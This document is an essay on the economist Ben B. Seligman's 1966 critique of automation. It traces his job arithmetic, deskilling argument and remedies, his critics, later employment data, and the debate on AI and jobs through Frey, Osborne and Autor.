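# Ben B. Seligman's 1966 critique of automation and the later debate over AI and jobs

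## Seligman's argument against automation, 1957–1966

Ben B. Seligman (1912–1970) was an American labour economist who studied automation's effects on workers for about ten years, first for trade unions and later as a professor. In *Most Notorious Victory: Man in an Age of Automation* (1966), he argued that machines were destroying jobs faster than the American economy could replace them, and that the remaining jobs were becoming less skilled and less meaningful. Many Americans worried about automation in the early 1960s, but Seligman was more pessimistic than most. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes him as gloomier than Robert Heilbroner, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, and cites chapter headings such as "Work Without Men" and "The Trauma We Await". Economists who write about artificial intelligence and employment have since revisited many of the same questions.

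Seligman wrote about three questions raised by automation: whether there will be enough jobs, who bears the burden of the change, and what the work is like. He tended to answer them together, but they are separate questions, and he could be wrong about the number of jobs and still be right about how the work changed.

Seligman came to the subject of automation through the unions. According to Donald Stabile's *Automation, workers and union decline* (2008), he taught high school and worked for the wartime price-control agency before joining the United Auto Workers as an analyst in 1956. A year later he became director of education and research at the Retail Clerks International Association, the shop workers' union. He left in 1965, when the University of Massachusetts at Amherst hired him as professor of economics and head of its labour research centre. He called himself an institutionalist,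 an economist who explains people's behaviour through laws, organisations and habits. Stabile, who recalls Seligman's seminar of autumn 1970, is sympathetic to his work but not uncritical of it.

### Automation, cybernation and unemployment

Automation is machinery that performs and regulates a process with little or no human intervention. Unlike older machinery, such as a power loom that someone has to watch for broken threads, an automated machine checks its own output and corrects itself. In *Statues of Daedalus*, the socialist writer Michael Harrington (1965) used "cybernation" for the next step, in which a computer directs the automated machines so that they can handle a far wider range of events.

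A machine that takes over a task displaces the worker who did it. Displacement does not always lead to unemployment, because the worker may find another job. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Structural unemployment persists because the people out of work lack the skills that open jobs require, or live in the wrong place for them. President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers put more weight on a third explanation, weak aggregate demand, meaning too little total spending on the economy's output. A government can raise aggregate demand by cutting taxes or spending more. The diagnosis mattered because a tax cut would put people back to work if the problem was weak demand, but might not if it was machines or skills.

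### The job arithmetic

Seligman set out his numbers in "Automation and the State", which Commentary published in June 1964. He began with productivity, or output per hour of work, which had grown by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947, by about 3 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and by 3.6 per cent from 1960 to 1963. The private labour force stood at 60 million, and 3.6 per cent of that is a little over 2.1 million. The economy therefore had to create 2.1 million new jobs a year to hold unemployment steady, and another 1.5 million for young people entering the work force.

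The rule behind the sum is an identity. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so, as long as the changes are small:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity

If productivity rises by 3.6 per cent a year, output has to rise by the same amount to keep employment unchanged. To absorb the young entrants as well, employment has to grow by 2.5 per cent (1.5 million on a base of 60 million), so output has to grow by about 6.1 per cent a year. Seligman noted that national output had grown by as much as 6 per cent in recent years, so on his figures the economy created barely enough jobs even in its best years.

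The 2.1 million figure is the number of workers an economy could do without if it produced no more than it had the year before. The American economy was growing, however, and the figure is not a count of people who lost their jobs.

Seligman's "Automation and the Unions", published in *Dissent* in winter 1965, includes a more frightening estimate that 40,000 jobs were being lost every week, or two million a year, a pace that would abolish the work force by 1999. The extract in Harry's Place's *From the Vaults* shows that Seligman credited this estimate to "private observers" and set it beside the Labor Department's far smaller forecast of 200,000 factory jobs lost a year. Multiplying the work force by the rate of productivity growth also gives about two million, so whoever produced the estimate may have failed to account for growth in output.

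Seligman was not always careful with figures. When defenders of automation pointed out that employment outside farming had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963, he replied in Commentary with a breakdown of that growth. Government hiring accounted for 46 per cent of the new jobs, government purchases for 19 per cent, nonprofit institutions for 16 per cent and part-time private jobs for 14 per cent. Only 5 per cent were full-time jobs that industry had created on its own. He concluded from this that 200,000 jobs a year had disappeared, which does not follow, because 5 per cent of 4.3 million is a gain of about 215,000 jobs over six years. The 200,000 figure looks more like the Labor Department's estimate, used in the wrong place.

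The breakdown supports his claim that private industry was adding few full-time jobs unaided. But it also attributes nearly two thirds of the growth, some 2.8 million jobs, to government hiring and buying, which is the effect that advocates of aggregate demand said public spending would have. Seligman answered that a laid-off factory worker did not have the skills for a government post, and his case against demand policy depends heavily on that answer.

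### Why he thought a tax cut would fail

Congress had just passed a large tax cut, which its backers expected to generate thirty billion dollars of extra demand. Seligman doubted that it would help the people who most needed it. One of his reasons was that firms will not produce more without a market, and there is no market when people have no jobs. This objection was weak, because a tax cut is meant to break that circle by giving people money to spend before anyone hires them.

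Seligman's better argument concerned the old industries that were shedding workers, such as cars, steel, food processing and clothing. He thought it most unlikely that their sales would grow fast enough to restore the lost jobs. The same arithmetic applies to a single industry as to a country. If car sales grow by 3 per cent a year and output per car worker grows by 4 per cent, the industry needs fewer workers every year, even in a boom. New spending would create jobs elsewhere, in occupations for which miners and packinghouse workers had no training. He wrote that growth of 6 per cent had brought nothing to the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

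The sociologist Daniel Bell made almost the same calculation in "The Bogey of Automation", an essay for The New York Review of Books in August 1965, but reached a different conclusion. Assuming 70 million workers and productivity growth of 3 per cent, he calculated that the economy needed two million new jobs a year, plus a million and a half for new entrants. He cited an estimate that output had to grow by 4.5 per cent a year to stop unemployment rising. It had grown that fast in only three of the previous eight years, which Bell blamed on the Eisenhower government's cautious budgets. He named Seligman among the writers who did not believe that the usual tools of demand policy could solve the problem.

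Bell and Seligman agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether economic growth would reach the people whom machines had displaced. Bell observed that the most spectacular productivity gain since the war had been in farming, while manufacturing productivity had grown by only 2.5 per cent a year. Seligman's figure of 3.6 per cent came from three years of data, which is weak evidence of a new era. Bell also cited the economist Robert Solow, who had found that the gaps in unemployment between regions had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and that the mix of occupations and industries among the unemployed had hardly changed. If machines were making particular kinds of worker unemployable, those gaps should have grown. Seligman listed the displaced workers trade by trade, but his article gives no figures showing that they made up a rising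 share of the unemployed. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, also answered Seligman by name, in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*.

Seligman made a forecast that later readers can check. He wrote in Commentary that a broad base of workers had once supported a narrow top of people who did not work. That pyramid was turning over, and "soon, perhaps in a decade or two", meaning between 1974 and 1984, a relative few would supply the material needs of the many. The phrase "material needs" makes the forecast ambiguous, since a country can make its goods with few workers and still employ nearly everyone in services. But the pyramid contrasts people who work with people who don't, and on that reading he was predicting that a much smaller share of Americans would have jobs at all.

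### A factory, a shop and a refinery

His confidence came partly from what he had seen in union research. In April 1957 he sent Victor Reuther of the auto workers a seven-page memorandum, which Stabile found in the union's archives. It describes Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, where automatic machine tools carried out more than 500 boring, drilling and milling operations without human help. The machines were synchronized and ran for a set number of cycles, and nobody had to watch them until the tools wore out. On one part of the line, 25 men did work that had once taken 117. In another operation, five workers at two machines had made 38 pieces an hour. After automation, one worker made 750, roughly a hundred times as many per person.

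These startling numbers are also the most favourable ones a researcher could pick, because they describe single operations and leave out the people who built, installed and repaired the machines. Seligman knew this, and the same memorandum listed the high cost of installation and maintenance, and the place of more highly skilled workers, among the questions Reuther should raise. Bell complained about the whole literature that spectacular examples prove nothing about the economy, and he was right about the number of jobs. But the Ford figures do show how quickly a particular group of workers could become unnecessary.

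In December 1959 Seligman, then at the retail clerks' union, warned its president about a newspaper report of a new checkout device. By July 1960 he had written a 27-page study, "Automation in Retailing and Distribution". Automated cash registers had already cut the time needed to serve a customer by a third, but most of the new equipment was in stockrooms and back offices, where it kept records and tracked inventory. Seligman also described a future grocery shop where a machine would scan the goods without a cashier, and he was sure that customers would get used to it. Shops did later adopt scanners, but they kept cashiers for decades.

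On page 229 of the book, according to Stabile's summary, Seligman describes a strike by the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers against Gulf Oil in which supervisors kept the automated refinery running. The union got a promise of 60 days' notice before layoffs. Strikes work by stopping production, so automation weakened the workers' position even where it had not yet eliminated jobs. This affects who pays for automation, because workers who cannot halt the plant have little power to bargain for a share of the savings.

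### Skill, control and alienation

Seligman also objected to deskilling, and this argument would stand even if every displaced worker found a new job. He was concerned with employers redesigning jobs to require less skill, rather than with people losing skills they stopped practising. The opening chapters of the book trace a long effort by businessmen to rely less on craftsmen by building their skill into machines. The latest stage was the numerically controlled machine tool, which follows coded instructions in place of a machinist's hands. Seligman granted that it did the job better than the machinist had.

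Seligman thought the machinist lost more than a wage, and he called the further loss alienation, a term he took from Karl Marx. Alienation is a worker's estrangement from work whose form and purpose the worker does not control. Seligman explained the idea in *On Work, Alienation, and Leisure* (1965) and again on pages 361 and 362 of his 1966 book. He argued that people judge their own worth by their work more than by anything else they do. In his view, a craftsman decides what shape the work will take, struggles with material that resists, and has reason to be proud of the result, whereas an automated process sets the shape in advance and leaves the worker to respond to it. He argued that such work becomes automatic behaviour and turns the people who do it into something like automatons.

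Seligman also drew on Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who held that people have an "instinct of workmanship", a desire to do useful things well. Veblen, however, rather approved of machines' effect on workers, because he thought that tending machines taught people to reason from cause to effect, and so to question their employers' money-minded habits. Stabile argues that Seligman could not have accepted this view, because it treated workers as passive material for the machine to shape.

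Stabile himself criticizes Seligman for blaming alienation on technology, where Marx blamed ownership. Marx held that workers are estranged because someone else owns the workshop and the product, so a shop full of hand tools can be just as alienating as an automated factory if a boss owns it. Seligman's account implies that an automated factory would alienate its workers even if they owned it. But Seligman also considered power in *It's No Accident* (1966), a review of Harrington's book *The Accidental Century*, where he doubted that technology had transformed human life by accident. He described a "new breed of utopians", including engineers, computer experts and corporate oligarchs, who aimed to control other people. He called Harrington's proposal for collective ownership of technology "not unreasonable".

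Seligman's evidence was weaker than his philosophical argument, and too thin to settle the dispute over how automation affected workers. His 1960 report quoted a retailing executive who said that automatic equipment took the fun out of the job, because clerks like to feel in control and even their mistakes give them a sense of importance. The book (pages 217 to 221) cites one study in which workers in automated offices were more ill-tempered and more often sick, and another in which office relations had begun to resemble those of a factory floor. By contrast, the sociologist Robert Blauner's research pointed to less alienation under automation, and the management writer Peter Drucker expected automation to bring more skilled jobs.

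His claims about skill also seem to conflict. In Commentary he said that most of the unemployed could not fill the available openings even after ten years of training, which suggests that work was becoming harder. In the book he said that automation was removing the skill from work. Both claims can be true only if they describe different jobs. Seligman seems to have seen it this way, since he wrote in the article that computers had wiped out many skills and created a few "more esoteric" occupations that needed far fewer people.

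### Why unions could protect only those inside

In 1960 Seligman still had hopes for collective bargaining. He recommended following the meat-packing company Armour, which had agreed with its unions the year before to set up an "Automation Fund". The company put in $500,000, and a committee of managers, union officials and neutral members was to study displacement and try out remedies (Killingsworth 1962, *Industrial Relations and Automation*). Within a few years Seligman had largely given up on this approach. He wrote in *Commentary* that profit-sharing, severance pay, transfers between plants and early retirement help workers who are still on the payroll, but do nothing for those who lost their jobs the year before or for school-leavers who have never had one.

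In Stabile's account, the book makes this argument case by case. John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers let the coal companies mechanise because he thought half a million well-paid miners were better than a million poor ones. He gained a reputation as a labour statesman, but several hundred thousand miners lost their jobs. On the West Coast docks, the longshoremen's union divided its workers into "A" men, who had regular jobs and benefits, and "B" men, whom employers called in when needed. When the docks automated, the harm fell on the "B" men, most of whom were Black. Airline pilots and flight engineers fought over who would sit in the cockpit of a jet. Seligman argued that this happened because an American union represents particular jobs, so when a job disappears, the union loses its leverage over the employer and has little duty to the worker.

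Automation also weakened unions by shifting workers out of the plants they had organized. Meat-packers closed their large city plants and opened smaller ones in towns where they could avoid the union and pay less. Displaced factory workers took jobs in shops and offices, where unions were weak and staff often sided with management. The AFL–CIO, the labour federation, was asking the federal government for retraining and relocation money, which Seligman took as an admission that bargaining could not deal with the effects of automation.

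### His remedies

Seligman had a low opinion of the federal government's efforts so far. Under the Area Redevelopment Act of 1961, it had committed over $200 million by the end of 1963 for perhaps 20,000 jobs in depressed areas. Under the Manpower Development and Training Act, 65,000 people had enrolled for retraining, 27,500 had received it in 1963, and 17,000 had put it to use. Congress had hoped for 400,000 retrained workers within three years. Seligman wanted retraining to continue, but he said it was not a solution to unemployment.

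The remedy he proposed earliest was a shorter working week at the same pay, which his union's executive board supported in 1960. It follows from the arithmetic once hours enter the sum:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour − growth in hours per worker

Shorter hours make the last term negative, which raises the number of workers needed for a given output. Cutting a 40-hour week to 38 would, on paper, make room for about three million more people in a work force of 60 million. But each hour of labour would also cost about 5 per cent more, equal to roughly a year and a half of productivity growth at Seligman's rate, and the higher cost would give employers another reason to buy machines. Seligman also defended shorter hours because they would give people more time to look after their children, educate themselves and take part in their communities.

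Seligman wanted public works for unskilled workers: roads, schools, housing, parks and urban transport, enough to employ several million people and teach them the basics of a trade. In March 1964 he had signed "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Johnson. The committee estimated that every billion dollars spent on public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, and asked for two billion or more a year. At that rate, three million jobs would have cost between 15 and 20 billion dollars.

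He also wanted the government to help people move to where the jobs were, and to make employers give more warning of layoffs. Studebaker had closed its car plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 on one week's notice, putting 7,000 people out of work, over 7 per cent of the city's workers. Sweden was his model. Its Labor Market Board located redundant workers, paid their travel and gave them an allowance to resettle, and it financed building in towns with high unemployment. Swedish unemployment was 1.5 per cent. The example supports his programme but weakens his forecast. If a modern industrial country could keep nearly everyone at work with travel grants and construction money, new machinery did not by itself put most people out of work.

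His last remedy was income without work, which he proposed in broader and narrower forms. In Commentary he proposed it only for those unlikely ever to work again, at least a million people besides the aged. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution went much further, asking for an adequate income for every individual and family as a right and arguing that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. In the book, he judged a guaranteed annual income the best plan open to the government (p. 295). His example was Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a set level and pays less as they earn more. He did not expect Congress to act quickly. The obstacles he listed in 1964 included the indifference of the well-off and the old rule that whoever does not work shall not eat.

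## Jobs and skills in the decades after 1966

When Seligman's book came out, the unemployment that had prompted it was already falling. The rate dropped from 7.1 per cent in May 1961 to 3.8 per cent in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. His critics thought this settled the matter. It did settle much of it, but one economist who reviewed the dispute that year thought the critics had answered the wrong question.

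### The replies of 1966

Dissent printed Herbert Simon's essay against Seligman and Seligman's reply in its July–August 1966 issue. Simon complained that Seligman, Heilbroner and others were diverting liberals from real problems to an imaginary one.

Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, as quoted in a retrospective on the debate in The American Interest. But he did not think this would leave people unemployed. In a letter answering Heilbroner, Simon (1966) agreed that farms and factories had shed workers, but pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment.

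Simon's theory relied on comparative advantage. Even if machines do every task better than people, machines are costly and limited in number, so employers gain most by using them where they outperform people by the widest margin and leaving the other tasks to people.

The historical record supports Simon on the causes of mass unemployment. According to the Economic Report of the President's *Civilian population and labor force, 1929–2014* (2015), the unemployment rate rose from 3.2 per cent in 1929 to 24.9 per cent in 1933 and had fallen to 1.2 per cent by 1944. Spending collapsed and then soared in those fifteen years, while machinery did not leap ahead and then fall back. However, this evidence is about past machines, and Simon expected much better ones.

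Heilbroner made roughly this point in his answer, which The New York Review of Books (1966) printed in May. He wrote that displaced workers had moved into services partly because labour-saving technology had been slow to reach that sector, and he guessed that it was about to arrive. If it displaced people from services as effectively as it had from farms and factories, the remaining options would be public jobs, shorter hours or both.

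The official answer came from the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Seligman had asked for a commission of this kind and, Stabile records, testified for a bill to create one. Its fourteen members included Daniel Bell, Robert Solow, Walter Reuther of the auto workers and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed the high unemployment of the late 1950s to weak demand. Output had grown by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent from 1953 to 1960, just as the labour force began to grow faster. The commission estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

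The commission acknowledged that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and cited coal mining, which lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. It recommended public jobs for the hard-core unemployed, a minimum family income and help with moving house, all of which Seligman also wanted. He and the commission disagreed far more about the cause of unemployment than about how the government should help the unemployed.

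Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, criticized the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, using horses as an analogy for workers. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, presumably all working. Their numbers had risen for as long as anyone had counted, and their working hours were getting shorter. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Leontief imagined a National Horse Commission, appointed in 1907, that would have predicted that the earlier trend would continue and later recommended tax cuts and public spending as jobs disappeared. He argued that no amount of deficit spending would have saved the horses, because the new demand would have gone to tractors.

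The fable shows a gap in the argument from comparative advantage. The argument implies that a worker is still worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on, just as a horse in 1950 could still pull a plough but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

Leontief did not expect people to share the horses' fate, because people vote. He remarked that a horse with stocks and bonds would have prospered long after losing its job. He therefore saw the issue as how a country divides its income between wage workers and the owners of machines. The commission, preoccupied with total demand, had largely passed over this question.

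### Employment from 1964 to 1979

Seligman's forecast depended on productivity growing by about 3.6 per cent a year, output growing too slowly to keep up, and new spending failing to reach the people who needed work. The next fifteen years are a fair test of the first two assumptions. The table uses employment figures from the Economic Report of the President and business-sector figures from *Productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1947-2000*.

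| Average growth per year (per cent) | 1964–73 | 1973–79 | 1964–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business output | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Output per hour | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Hours worked in business | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Civilian employment | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Seligman's own arithmetic works well here. Subtracting productivity growth of 2.3 per cent from output growth of 4.0 per cent gives 1.7 per cent, the rate at which hours of work grew. The number of people with jobs grew faster than hours because the average working week got shorter and because government, which is not included in the business figures, was hiring.

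Seligman was right that output would not grow by 6 per cent a year for long. He was wrong about productivity, which never settled at 3.6 per cent and slowed sharply after 1973. Had it grown at his rate while output grew by 4.0 per cent, hours of work would have risen by only 0.4 per cent a year, and he would have had his crisis. (This is a little unfair to his critics, since faster productivity growth would probably have raised output as well.)

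Seligman had worried about finding jobs for 1.5 million new workers a year. Between 1964 and 1979 the labour force grew by more than 2.1 million a year, as the baby boomers grew up and married women took jobs. Employment still rose from 69.3 million to 98.8 million, and unemployment only went from 5.2 to 5.8 per cent. The share of Americans aged 16 and over with jobs rose from 55.7 per cent in 1964 to 57.8 per cent in 1974 and 59.5 per cent in 1984. Seligman had pictured a pyramid turning over by one of those later dates, with a few workers supporting everyone else.

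The Vietnam War complicates the early part of this record. In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, Bell quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed unemployment would survive another war like Korea. By 1969 unemployment was down to 3.5 per cent, and the armed forces had about 800,000 more people than in 1964. If all of those additional people had otherwise been unemployed civilians, the 1969 rate would have been about 4.5 per cent, still lower than in 1964. War spending mattered more than the draft, but it is a form of aggregate demand, so the fall in unemployment counts against Seligman, who had compared the tax cut to lighting a match to Antarctica.

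The 1970s fit the commission's view less well. Unemployment reached 8.5 per cent in 1975, and business prices had risen by 20 per cent in two years, so the government could not restore full employment simply by spending more. Leontief had seen the danger in 1966, when he complained that the commission never asked how to stop extra demand from raising wages and prices. But the slump is poor evidence for Seligman's view. If machines had been replacing workers faster, output per hour should have jumped, but it was growing more slowly than at any time since the war.

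His third assumption, that growth would bypass displaced workers, proved more accurate. The share of men with jobs fell from about 77 per cent in 1964 to 74 per cent in 1979, while women's employment rose steeply. Some of the men without jobs were students or had retired early, but the economist Chinhui Juhn, in a 1992 study of 1967 to 1987, found that withdrawal from work was concentrated among men with little schooling and low wages. An analysis of data from 1974 and 1975 in the Monthly Labor Review (1980) confirmed that areas with a lot of manufacturing were likely to suffer more unemployment in a recession. Imports, plant closures and falling demand for steel and coal hurt these workers along with automation, and the national totals cannot separate the causes. Seligman was wrong to think that so many people would share the miners' experience that the country would run short of jobs.

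Leontief was concerned with the division of income between workers and owners. An index of labour's share, calculated by dividing labour cost per unit of output by the price of that output, was almost the same in the business sector in 1979 as in 1964, and by 2000 it had fallen by about 4 per cent. Up to 1979, then, workers as a group had not lost income share to owners, and change harmed some workers much more than others.

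### The scanned checkout

In a 1960 report on retailing, Seligman predicted a grocery checkout that would scan goods without a cashier. The scanner arrived on 26 June 1974, when a cashier at a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, passed a pack of chewing gum over one. Seligman already knew the chain, since Stabile lists Marsh Foodliners among the six grocery companies covered in a research report Seligman wrote for the retail clerks' union in 1958.

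The scanner became cashiers' main tool, although Seligman had expected it to replace them, and most shops still have a cashier. The machine read the price, which had been the slowest part of the job, but somebody still had to move the goods, weigh the tomatoes, take the money and watch for theft. Cheaper checkouts also made it easier to run large stores with many lanes. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* reports that employers had 3.46 million cashiers on their payrolls 29 years after the first scan, and it describes the work as usually involving electronic scanners.

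The number of cashiers began to fall later, and has fallen slowly. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* counted 3.31 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* puts the number at 3.11 million in 2025 and projects 2.91 million in 2035, a loss of about 200,000 jobs and the largest of any occupation. The agency's profile of the job attributes the decline to self-service checkouts and online shopping. The agency still expects about 521,300 openings a year as cashiers retire or move to other work.

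Self-checkout is only partly automation, because the scanner and till do some of the work but customers do much of what cashiers used to do, without pay. An engineer might say that Seligman's cashierless shop is only half automated. It makes little difference to cashiers whether a machine or a customer takes over their work, and 50 years has been long enough for most of those affected to leave by choice. The job they leave pays poorly, with median earnings of $32,880 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

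### Whether work lost its skill

In Seligman's day, the strongest evidence against his account of deskilling and alienation came from Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964). Blauner compared printers, textile workers, car assemblers and chemical workers, relying heavily on a 1947 survey of factory employees. He asked whether they controlled their work, saw its purpose, could express themselves in it and belonged to a community. Alienation was low among printers, who still practised a craft, higher among textile workers and highest on the car assembly line. It fell again in the automated chemical plants, where operators watched gauges, walked about, set their own pace and took responsibility for a whole process.

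Seligman rejected this conclusion, citing the studies of automated offices. Both men may have accurately described what they saw. A chemical operator who runs a plant and a clerk who feeds a computer both work with automated equipment, but only the operator has much to decide. Chemical workers also had secure jobs in a growing industry, which probably improved their mood. In a later test, the British sociologist Duncan Gallie (1978) compared oil refineries in Britain and France that used much the same technology. The French workers were far more hostile to management. Gallie attributed the difference to how managers and unions behaved, which is hard to reconcile with either Blauner's optimism about automation or Seligman's pessimism.

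Discontent with work was widespread. *Work in America* (1973), by a task force for the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare, reported that only 24 per cent of blue-collar workers and 43 per cent of white-collar workers would choose the same kind of work again. People gave much more positive answers when polls simply asked whether they were satisfied, so the measured extent of discontent depends on the question. The task force blamed employers' practice of splitting work into small, repetitive tasks, which mostly predated automation.

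Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, turned this into a general theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution so that they hold the knowledge and can hire cheaper workers to follow instructions. Numerical control was one of his main examples, as it had been one of Seligman's. A machinist who knows how to cut a part has bargaining power but can lose it when a programmer in an office takes over that knowledge. Employers could have let machinists write the programs, and in some shops they did. Braverman's account is more convincing than Seligman's on this point because it explains why employers would separate the two jobs.

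Neither Seligman nor Braverman measured skill across the whole workforce. When the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American research in the 1980s, he noted that average skill can change because the content of jobs changes or because people move from one kind of job to another. Studies of single trades often found deskilling, while studies of the whole workforce tended to find that the complexity of work had stayed about the same or risen slightly, partly because professional and technical jobs were growing. A machinist's job can therefore become less skilled while the average rises, because the average includes newly hired engineers and nurses. Spenner found much less evidence about autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, which mattered most to Seligman.

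In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which tasks computers can do, rather than whether computers raise or lower skill. They called a task routine if a programmer can write down the rules for it. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly are routine, though both take practice. Writing a legal brief and managing people are non-routine, and so is driving a truck through a city, which requires little schooling but constant adjustment. The economists predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks, make workers more productive at non-routine thinking and persuasion, and have little direct effect on non-routine manual work.

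They tested this by matching government ratings of what each occupation involved to employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, work shifted from routine tasks towards non-routine analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was larger in industries that computerized faster. Tasks also changed within occupations that kept the same name. They estimated that the model explained about 60 per cent of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

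This partly reconciles Seligman's two claims about skill. If computers take over the rule-bound tasks in the middle of the skill range, a skilled clerk or machinist loses a decent job while the openings are for engineers above and cleaners below. Autor later called this pattern polarization, and The American Interest dates its first signs to the years after the recession of 1973–74. However, the ratings cover what people did at work and provide little information about whether they had any control over it.

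### Speed-up and weaker unions

In *Labor's End*, the historian Jason Resnikoff (2022) questions whether these workers were experiencing automation at all. He argues that the word served as an ideology that let employers present harder, faster work as progress towards a world without labour, and that many of their critics on the left believed them. His case studies include factories where managers installed new equipment and then employed as many people as before, or more, at a faster pace. Radicals who looked for displaced workers had trouble finding enough of them. Todd Gitlin, a leader of the 1960s student movement, admitted that they had failed to make "a case for the quantitative impact of cybernation".

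This criticism damages Seligman's job forecast but supports his complaint about the quality of work. A well-known example is the General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio, which combined welding robots with an assembly line running at about 100 cars an hour. Workers there struck in 1972 over the pace and the loss of jobs on the line.

Chris Tilly shows in Catalyst's *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* that Resnikoff pushes the argument too far. Tilly calculates that the value each factory worker added, after allowing for inflation, grew more than twofold from 1947 to 1974 and did so again over the years to 1997. Faster work cannot explain most of that increase. Employment could hold steady in an automating plant because lower costs led to lower prices and higher sales, or because new machines often broke down in their early years and needed people to keep them running. On this view, the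 machines did save labour, and managers also used their arrival as an excuse to rewrite the work rules.

Seligman foresaw that workers would not have the strong unions they might have used to resist. Around a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, about a fifth in 1983 and about a tenth by the early 2020s. Stabile credits Seligman with seeing this earlier than almost any other economist, at a time when many thought union power was growing. Stabile also asks whether Seligman had the right explanation, since manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy and companies moved plants to the South and then abroad. He argues that automation made those moves easier, because a factory that needs little skill can open almost anywhere.

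Employers also fought unions harder, and American law allowed it. In a review that Stabile quotes, Seligman wrote that managers encouraged votes to remove unions whenever they could get away with it. Canadian factories and offices adopted much the same machines, often from the same companies, yet close to 30 per cent of Canadian employees are still union members or covered by union contracts. Automation probably weakened unions in both countries, but it cannot explain why they declined so much more in the United States.

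## Forecasts and evidence on AI and employment, 2013–2026

Seligman wrote in 1964 that relatively few people might supply everyone's material needs "in a decade or two". Nearly fifty years later, two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, gave almost the same timeframe for computers that learn from data. Their estimate revived the old argument about jobs. People still wrongly quote it as a forecast.

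### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 per cent of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations was automatable, meaning that computer-controlled equipment could do its tasks if it had enough data. They chose occupations they felt sure about.

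To extend those 70 judgements to all 702 occupations in their data, Frey and Osborne assumed that machines would stay weak at handling things dexterously in cramped or untidy places, having original ideas, and dealing with people. They represented these weaknesses with nine ratings from O*NET, a federal database that scores occupations on such requirements. They then used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and gives each new case a probability. Cashiers had a 97 per cent probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne counted any occupation above 70 per cent as high risk, and those occupations employed 47 per cent of the work force.

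Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new jobs. American employment rose from about 144 million in 2013 to 161 million in 2023, which counts against reading their figure as a forecast but does not refute the estimate itself. A stronger criticism is that the mathematics adds little to the workshop participants' original judgments. If the participants were wrong about what machines could do, the classifier extended their error to 702 occupations.

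Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at workers' tasks instead of their job titles, because people with the same title often do different things. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability of automation, for instance, but nearly all the salespeople in the survey spent time with customers or colleagues. On average, the study classed only 9 per cent of jobs as automatable, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria.

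Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's scores, so their lower figure is not independent evidence. It also depends on the assumption that conversation is hard to automate, which seemed more plausible in 2016 than it does now.

Frey and Osborne had relied on the same assumption, but they revised it after chatbots arrived. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published a decade after their first paper, concluded that AI had widened the scope of automation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, remote jobs were now more likely to be automated, and talking to people face to face would become more valuable. Frey and Osborne still thought creative jobs fairly safe, but expected creative workers to face more competition and lower pay as AI made content easier to produce. They also expected most firms to keep a person checking chatbots' output because it can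 include fabricated information. Much of the revision therefore concerns pay and competition, which the percentage of jobs at risk does not measure.

### Autor on why jobs persisted

David Autor's research on routine tasks helped to explain the loss of mid-skilled jobs. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he argued first that machines usually take over some of a worker's tasks and make the remaining ones more valuable. His best-known example is the cash machine. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards.

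Rising demand explains much of that outcome, but demand does not always rise enough to preserve jobs. Americans did not eat many times more food when farming became more productive, and agriculture's share of employment fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000. Farm workers' children found other jobs because people saved money on food and spent it on other things. Teller employment also fell eventually as customers moved to banking by phone, and there are now fewer than 400,000 tellers.

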